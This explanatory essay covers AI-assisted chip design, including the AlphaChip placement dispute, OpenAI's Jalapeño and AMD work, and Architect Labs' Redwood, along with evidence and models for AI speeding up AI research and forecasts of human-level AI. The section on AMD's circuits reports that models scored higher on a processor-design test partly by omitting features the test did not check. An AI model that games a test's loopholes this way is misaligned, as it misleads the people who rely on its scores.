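Google's AlphaChip automates one part of layout, the placement of macros. Macros are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and their positions affect the length of the wires and therefore the chip's speed and power use. If a design has 100 macros and the computer can put each in any free cell of a 1,000-cell grid, there are about 10<sup>298</sup> arrangements. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to find a good one:

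1. The computer divides the area into a grid and groups the small standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. A conventional program then positions the clusters as if forces acted between them.
4. The computer calculates a cost from the wire length W, the crowding of parts D, and the congestion of wires C: cost = W + λD + γC, where λ and γ set how much the last two count.
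5. The network receives the negative of this cost as its reward, and gradient descent makes well-rewarded placements more likely.

Training changes the network instead of breeding a population of layouts, so this is not evolutionary search. But the cost function can mislead, as a fitness function can, because it stands in for the finished chip's power, speed and area, which take much longer to calculate.

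The Google team published the method in *Nature* in June 2021, claiming that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on every important measure. The network had already practised on 20 other blocks, which the team calls pre-training. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to lay out one test processor nearly as well as the pre-trained network did in six.

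Goldie and her co-authors, who led the work, say that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the next generation, and 7 in its Axion processors. Each layout covers one block, not a whole chip. The chip designer MediaTek says it has extended the method for its own products.

### Does AlphaChip beat older methods?

Critics ask whether AlphaChip does better than an old and simple method, simulated annealing. This method starts with some layout and makes a random change, such as swapping two macros. If the cost falls, it keeps the change. If the cost rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability

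e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>,

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. When T is 1, the method accepts a change that raises the cost by 1 about 37% of the time, but when T is 0.2 it does so less than 1% of the time. Early on, it can therefore leave the kind of small hill that trapped Hillis's sorting programs.

In 2022 a second group at Google claimed that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. Google did not publish the study, and Goldie and colleagues quote an internal committee's finding that the experiments did not support the study's claims. Cheng and colleagues published their own comparison at a conference in 2023. Igor Markov, a co-author of the unpublished study, drew on both studies in a critique that also alleged misconduct by the *Nature* authors. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal as concluding that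 "there is little that actually needs correcting".

Several of the people involved have a stake in the dispute. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Andrew Kahng, one of the academic critics, was the senior author of RePlAce. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company on the strength of AlphaChip.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the 2023 test had not run their method properly. The revised study, which uses the software as it stood in February 2025, answers most of their objections:

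| Objection | 2023 test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's own pre-trained network, among others |
| Too few processes collecting experience (512 in *Nature*) | 26 | 256 |
| Too few graphics processors (16 in *Nature*) | 8 | 8 |
| Training stopped too early | Between 160,000 and 350,000 steps on the four blocks with published curves | 400 rounds, twice the number Google suggests |
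| Outdated manufacturing processes | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres as well |

Annealing and human experts still outperformed the latest AlphaChip, and annealing used far less computing power. Cheng and colleagues had also improved their annealing program, which now achieved cost-function values up to 26% lower than their earlier version with a quarter of the resources. They defend training with fewer processors by citing a Google paper that found that adding collecting processes speeds up training without improving the result.

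Cheng and colleagues also tested a commercial placer from Cadence. Goldie and colleagues had called this unfair because the software came out years after their method. Cheng and colleagues answer that Cadence has offered the placer since 2019, though they ran a later version. Goldie and colleagues also report a blind test inside Google in May 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Standard licences forbid them to publish such comparisons, so outsiders cannot check the results.

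The critics now have the better case on the public tests. Google's use of the layouts shows they are good enough for expensive chips, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse on the same blocks. Google's blocks are not public, and a network trained on many similar TPU blocks may well do better on them than on the processors the critics could test.

### Jalapeño

Language models can help design the circuits themselves, as well as position them. OpenAI used its models to help design Jalapeño, a chip for running trained AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 24 June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that the company's models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first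 homegrown AI chip* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to deploy the chip by the end of the year.

The nine months exclude work done before the first RTL. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, compares them with an older norm of 18 months to two years. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. It is unclear how much time AI saved, because nobody designed the same chip without it. Ho also credits talented engineers and says the team avoided difficult technologies such as chip stacking.

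The early models were weaker than today's. OpenAI says it began using o3-mini on the design in early 2025, which fits the tape-out date of November 2025 given by Shan and colleagues. Ho says the work started in November 2025, but a nine-month project that began then could not have had chips running in a laboratory by June 2026.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI compared some AI-assisted circuits with human-designed versions. According to Tom's Hardware, the gains in power, performance and area were 56% for one multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers, and 10% for an accumulator, which keeps a running total. Whole units improved less than the best circuits inside them. The matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication, shrank by 10%, and the vector unit by 8%.

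In a later post, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI estimates area savings of 10% for the matrix unit, as before, and 13% for the vector unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. If the two units together filled half the chip, savings of 10 to 13% would free 5 to 6% of the chip's area. All of the reported percentages come from OpenAI, but the new circuits do work in the finished chips.

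Shan and colleagues watched the Jalapeño chip run several language models in OpenAI's laboratory, where it produced more text per unit of electricity than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They caution that OpenAI supplied the figures and that Blackwell uses an older kind of memory. They attribute the result mainly to designing the hardware and software together, so it doesn't measure how much AI contributed. A second version, which was already being manufactured when they wrote, should do about 25% more work for the same power.

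### AMD's circuits and a test with a loophole

OpenAI has since applied the same approach to chips from AMD. It reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI describes this as a year of progress in less than five months. Its model rewrote the RTL, then used Synopsys tools to check that each circuit still behaved correctly and to measure the trade-offs. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture, and has verified smaller gains on its next processor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI did not name the models it used.

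OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors. The models had to increase the number of instructions each processor ran per second, which is the number completed per clock cycle multiplied by the clock rate. A processor that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 100 million cycles per second runs 50 million instructions per second. A new design that completes 0.8 per cycle at 70 million cycles per second runs 56 million, so it is faster overall despite its slower clock. A design scored zero if it gave wrong answers or took up more than 16 times the original area.

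With about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) for each attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. All five models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI suggests this is partly because a model that started from the requirements could leave out features of the original that the test did not require, such as counters that monitor performance. OpenAI proposes to require the missing features and set a tighter limit on area.

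### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, claims to have automated much more of the process. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an AI chip design for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two people wrote the architectural specification. The company says its AI system then generated all of the RTL, tests, proofs and low-level software in under two weeks, and could usually produce and recheck a new version within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

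The company had not taped Redwood out by late September. The design ran on an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip on which Thompson evolved his circuit. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, reported on 20 September that physical design and manufacture were still to come, and gave these figures for a small Qwen language model:

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
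| Redwood on an FPGA at 250 MHz, measured | 12.1 | Not stated |
| Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano at 1,020 MHz, measured | 28 | 2.59 watts |
| Redwood on a Samsung 8-nanometre process, projected | 49 | 1.335 watts |

The company's claim of 3.4 times as much work per watt comes from the projected row:

(49 / 28) × (2.59 / 1.335) ≈ 3.4.

Running on existing hardware, Redwood was less than half as fast as Nvidia's product. If its speed rises in proportion to its clock rate, it would have to run at about 1,010 MHz to reach 49 tokens per second, and its memory would have to keep up. Custom chips usually run much faster than FPGAs, so the projection is plausible. But R&D World reports that Nvidia's next Jetson is due in the first half of 2027, so a manufactured Redwood may face a stronger competitor.

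Architect Labs says that the tests for every block reached at least 95% coverage and that the first version it moved to the FPGA had no bugs. Coverage measures how much of the code and how many of the listed situations the tests exercised. It doesn't measure how many errors remain, since a test can run a line of code without trying the numbers that make it fail. Before Architect Labs announced Redwood, *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?*, an article on the Finnish electronics news site ETN, described provable verification as the company's boldest claim.

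*Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, also reports that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next version, and calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. Darth Sahara describes a much narrower experiment, in which Qwen suggested better timing and faster routines for its own operations.

### Smaller designs, one of them taped out

AI agents had produced a whole design before Redwood. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor gave its system a 219-word description of a processor. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the system, working alone, produced a complete layout file in 12 hours, and compares the processor's speed with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres, so more than 150,000 copies would fit on a die of 800 square millimetres, roughly the largest that factories can print in one piece. Verkor tested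 the design only in simulation (Kundu, *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*).

The processor follows RISC-V, an open standard, so the language models may have seen similar designs in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges this objection, and also that the first system was weak on architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. The new version therefore built something less familiar, an accelerator for TurboQuant, which is a method of compressing the data a language model stores about the text it has already read. The work took about 80 hours.

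*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an amateur project that did reach tape-out. One person, working evenings and weekends with a group of AI agents, designed and checked a small network and submitted it to a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small designs share. The project took five weeks and started with only a public library of mathematics. The paper compares this with earlier verified software systems, which took expert teams years.

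### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google for the AI company Anthropic and then founded Ricursive Intelligence, which wants to use AI to design better chips and those chips to train better AI. The company says it is "recursively accelerating the path to artificial superintelligence" in its entry on the website of DAC, a chip-design conference (DAC, *Ricursive*). The entry lists AlphaChip and three later award-winning papers as the team's record. Ricursive raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it.

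Ricursive's products cover less of chip design than this aim suggests. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, the company works on synthesis, placement and routing, and sign-off, which come after specification, architecture, RTL and verification. EDA companies automated these later stages long ago. Ricursive hopes to cut design from years to weeks by training on many kinds of chip, but faster layout alone cannot do that if people still need months to write and check the RTL. Peddie notes in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that, according to critics, self-improving AI has so far worked only for narrow tasks.

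### How much of this is evolution?

Few of these methods are evolutionary search:

| Method | How it finds better designs | Evolutionary search? |
|---|---|---|
| RePlAce | Follows the slope of a formula | No |
| AlphaChip | Trains a network by reinforcement learning | No |
| Simulated annealing | Changes one layout at random and sometimes accepts a worse one | Nearly |
| The critics' improved annealing | Runs several searches and replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones | Yes |
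| AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit | A language model edits programs from an archive | Yes |
| OpenAI's work for Jalapeño and AMD | A language model proposes changes and EDA tools test them | Not as OpenAI describes it |
| Redwood | An AI system generates versions of a block and compares them | Only in part |

In the AlphaChip dispute, the critics used the method closest to natural selection. Their improved annealing uses a 1994 technique called "go with the winners", which copies good layouts and discards bad ones, though people chose the measure used to compare them.

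OpenAI's approach involves repeated trial and selection. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on a podcast in October 2025 that the company takes parts humans have optimised and will "just pour compute into it" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it keeps a population of designs and builds new ones from the best. Architect Labs' system selected among versions of some blocks by area and timing, but it would also need to build new versions from the winners to count as evolutionary search.

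### What people still decide

In all the commercial projects, people choose the chip's purpose and set the limits within which the AI system works. At Cognichip, another start-up, the AI system builds and tests several architectures, but engineers pick one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns*, a chapter of an online textbook in progress, says that architects must also decide which parts of the design an AI system may change and what evidence is good enough to act on. For a phone chip with a 3-watt limit, for example, a quick estimate of average power doesn't prove that the chip will stay cool under steady use.

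OpenAI used conventional EDA tools for the final checks on Jalapeño, and Ho told Tom's Hardware that there is "no real alternative today". People also decide whether a better design is worth making. Ho doubts that OpenAI will run such fast projects back to back, because a chip only 2% better would not justify replacing the ones already in its data centres.

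## Do better chips and programs produce better designers?

Computers can already help design better chips, but a runaway process also requires each improvement to make the next one easier. I. J. Good described such a process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

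The conclusion needs a further premise about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, the successor designs one that is 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than 2.4 times as good as the first. Alternatively, the improvements could stay the same size while each takes twice as long as the last.

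Today's AI systems help develop their successors in two ways. They help design chips, which provide more computing power for training. They also help write the programs that train and run AI models, so the same chips accomplish more.

### Waiting for the factory

The chip loop is slow because manufacturing chips takes time. OpenAI's Jalapeño took nine months to design, and its planned deployment was about a year after tape-out, so even instant design would have cut the total time by less than half.

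Better chips also account for only part of the growth in AI computation. Fivefold growth a year amounts to about seven orders of magnitude in a decade, and the gains in energy efficiency that Epoch AI measured account for only about two of them. The other five have to come from using more electricity, by buying more or larger chips and running them for longer.

Most of the improvement in chips seems to come from design rather than manufacturing. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run trained models had risen a thousandfold in about ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to less precise numbers, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, 2 to skipping multiplications by zero, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing contributed about an eighth of the total.

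If the same proportions hold for training, chip design accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training computation, better manufacturing for about 4%, and higher spending and longer training runs for the rest. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for energy with figures for speed. It implies that AI systems that doubled the pace of design progress would raise yearly growth in training computation from fivefold to a little over sevenfold. Those systems would also have to find new kinds of improvement, because chips already use short number formats.

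### When does the software loop speed up?

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a researcher can try a new training method on a small model within days. Using that method in a leading model still requires training the leading model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three successive unreleased models between July and October 2026.

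A single number, r, decides whether this loop accelerates in the simplest model of it. Hold the number of chips fixed. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much the same chips can accomplish, and let C be all the research effort spent so far. Then r is the number of times S doubles when C doubles:

S ∝ C<sup>r</sup>

To double S, researchers must multiply C by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new effort as the one before. Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that doubling their efficiency doubles the effort they supply each day. The effort needed rises by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup> while the supply rises by a factor of 2, so

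time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 6.3 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 3.3 years |

At r = 1.2, the waiting times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 years. That can't happen, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, so r must eventually fall. We can use the model to ask whether acceleration would begin, but not to predict where it would stop.

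Its most doubtful assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, doubling the labour alone raises effective effort by only 41% (a factor of √2). The loop then accelerates only if r exceeds 2, and at r = 1.2 each doubling would take 26% longer than the last. The true effect may lie between these two cases, since more efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

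Economists are working on fuller versions. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed one in a July 2026 note for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The paper they describe models whether feedback in AI research could be strong enough to keep that research accelerating.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the software loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and internal data on how the company trains its models and divides its computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews, and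 that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

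From this and other evidence, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and everything else would have added the remaining 0.2. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

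People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own at the most important stages of training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated that finding in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

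METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms. It found no significant ones, but its view of them changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this result.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

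### Is it really twice as fast?

The figure of 1.9 depends on the data used. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

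The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The unreleased models make a single jump less convincing as the whole explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included the internal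 models.

Rodriguez also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the scores were the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. This is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't help us choose between 1.4 and 2, which both lie within METR's range. The public evidence for some acceleration is much better than the evidence for its exact size.

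The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. In August the company said the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the threshold.

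### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while computation still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If computation used to contribute only half as much as algorithms, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

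Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, a factor of 4 to 9. The required factor grows over time because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra arrives at roughly 10, but says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, so they only weakly support the number. People put little effort into their answers, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

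The quantity of code provides another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

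If Cotra is right, AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast. Limited computation and harder discoveries offset most of the gain, and both could offset more of it as AI continues to help build better AI.

### Sixteen minutes

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to research at all. A common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam compared horizons projected from benchmarks with records of the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI.

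The real horizon at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because benchmark times come from people with general skills. A specialist may work up to ten times faster, but that is too small a difference to explain the whole gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

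OpenAI's own account of the data, *Research acceleration*, is more favourable. It reports that from March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

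Both descriptions can be accurate, because a demand for 80% success shortens the horizon a great deal. An assistant can also save time without being reliable. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and a researcher spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result. When the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. The average time is then

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes,

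compared with 180 without the agent, so the researcher works about one and a half times as fast. If nobody checked the results, more than half of them would be wrong.

Naam's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that AI can already run research by itself, but much weaker against METR's finding, which mostly concerns AI as an assistant. It also comes from different companies. Naam also summarizes work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that challenges METR more directly. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR confidently ruled out only one such input, faster growth in training computation.

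The tasks that AI systems handle worst are also the hardest to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added evidence from METR's tests of public models in a November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that measurement is getting harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially at some of the work. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

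The pattern exists partly because reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer, but is hard to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, where the value of a choice may not be clear for years. An AI system that is excellent at running experiments but poor at choosing them would still speed up research, but people would have to make the choices, and their speed would limit how fast the loop could run.

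### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the claim of runaway growth needs unusually strong evidence, because ability would have to grow at an accelerating pace for a long time. He expects several forces to slow that growth.

One reason a feedback loop might fade is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that keeping the density of transistors doubling every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This large decline in what each researcher achieves doesn't by itself imply that the loop would fade. Eighteenfold growth in research effort is a little over four doublings, and over about four decades it produced some twenty doublings of density. In the model above, that makes r about 5, well over the threshold of 1.

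That figure doesn't transfer directly to AI software, because chipmakers had ever larger budgets for factories and equipment, while the software loop has a fixed number of chips. But the figure does show that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping the loop, as long as researchers' productivity rises faster than the difficulty of the problems.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If 20% of the work in AI research cannot go any faster, speeding up the other 80% without limit makes the whole only five times as fast, which would be dramatic but not an explosion. That 20% could be time spent waiting for experiments, or for people to choose between projects.

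Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in areas such as chess. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. General intelligence has no known natural unit, so it's unclear which scale is right.

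His last point, that physical limits must eventually end any such growth, is certainly true, but it leaves open whether those limits lie below human-level intelligence or far above it. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so it is at least physically possible for a machine to match them using far less power than today's data centres.

### Where the METR result leaves the loop

Faster progress today does not mean that progress will keep accelerating, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the two questions separately. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, divides the software loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

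METR's findings most strengthened his confidence in the link from better models to research labour. Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he had expected a large increase in labour to require much more.

He learned less about the link from labour to total effort. Progress roughly doubled while growth in training computation did not speed up, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra computation. This result does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computation would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers with a fixed supply of chips could never discover them.

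Davidson slightly raised his estimate of how strongly research effort leads to better models. If non-AI causes started the acceleration in late 2025, some discoveries may have been easier to make than expected. He notes that sceptics who deny that AI supplied much extra labour have to explain the faster progress by a higher return on research effort or by large increases in hiring or in computation for experiments.

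Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way". This is a reasonable reading, because we can't infer r from the acceleration at Anthropic. People still do much of the research there, and the company keeps adding chips, whereas in the model AI does the research on a fixed number of chips. Even if r is below 1, handing the research over to AI could make progress much faster for a while before it slowed.

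Very little of this acceleration seems to come from evolutionary search, though the redactions could hide some. One Anthropic researcher, quoted by Rodriguez, said promising discoveries happened because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This process involves variation and selection, but a person does the selecting, and nothing suggests that the researchers keep a population of ideas and systematically breed new ones from the best. The clearest published example of evolutionary search helping to train a leading model is still AlphaEvolve, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Doubling the efficiency of training would take about seventy gains of that size.

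## When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

Published dates for human-level AI run from 2027 to the end of the century. Averaging them would mean little, because they refer to different events. Nearly all are forecasts of human-level machines built by any method. The only dates for rerunning evolution come from calculations about the growth of computing power.

### How long Moore's law would need

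Shulman and Bostrom judged that a century of Moore's law would not be enough to rerun evolution. At the pace they assumed in 2012, computers would reach the corrected low end of their range in the early 2130s. They thought specialised hardware and longer runs would gain only a few orders of magnitude.

A designed search would bring this date forward by 6.7 years for every order of magnitude of computation it saved. Saving five orders of magnitude gives about 2099, and saving ten gives about 2066. With 18, the K computer could have run the search in 2012. Since nobody knows how large the saving would be, this method gives no useful date for a designed search.

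Training runs have since grown much faster than Moore's law, but the electricity needed would stop that growth long before a run reached Cotra's evolution anchor.

### Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec also reasoned from computing power, but he asked when a computer could match one brain. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, written in 2008, he started with the retina. Its circuits detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. His work on robot vision had taught him that one such detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so the retina's work comes to

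10<sup>6</sup> × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this circuitry, so matching it would take roughly 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. A personal computer in 2008 ran 10<sup>10</sup>, so it had to become 10,000 times as fast to match the brain. That takes about 13 doublings, or 20 to 27 years if speed doubles every 18 months to two years. Moravec predicted a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and expected robots to surpass people well before 2050.

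By Hans Moravec's measure, computer hardware is already powerful enough for human-level AI. A single H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ten times his figure for the brain, though it costs far more than a personal computer. His forecast for robots was too optimistic. He expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with lizard-like minds that could vacuum, dust and deliver packages, but no such robot was on sale by then.

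*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the general argument behind such dates: cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, and the software will follow within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The retina calculation supports only the hardware part of this argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, gave such extrapolations very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle.

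Moravec wrote that his path roughly repeats the evolution of human intelligence, ten million times faster. He meant that robots would progress from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse, then a monkey, then a person. Engineers would write the programs at each stage, so this is not a forecast about evolutionary search.

### Always twenty years away?

People often complain that experts always expect human-level AI in about twenty years. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some support for this in a collection of published predictions, over a third of which put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites later work by Armstrong and Sotala for the same tendency. The survey it reports, from 2012 and 2013, fits this tendency fairly well, with a median estimate of 2040.

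The data behind this pattern come from a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual predictions in a later collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, also reported an error in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, but the error does not affect the clustering.

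Muehlhauser noted a weaker version of the complaint, that someone with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems rash without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident. By his reading, the median forecast had moved back about one year for each year that passed.

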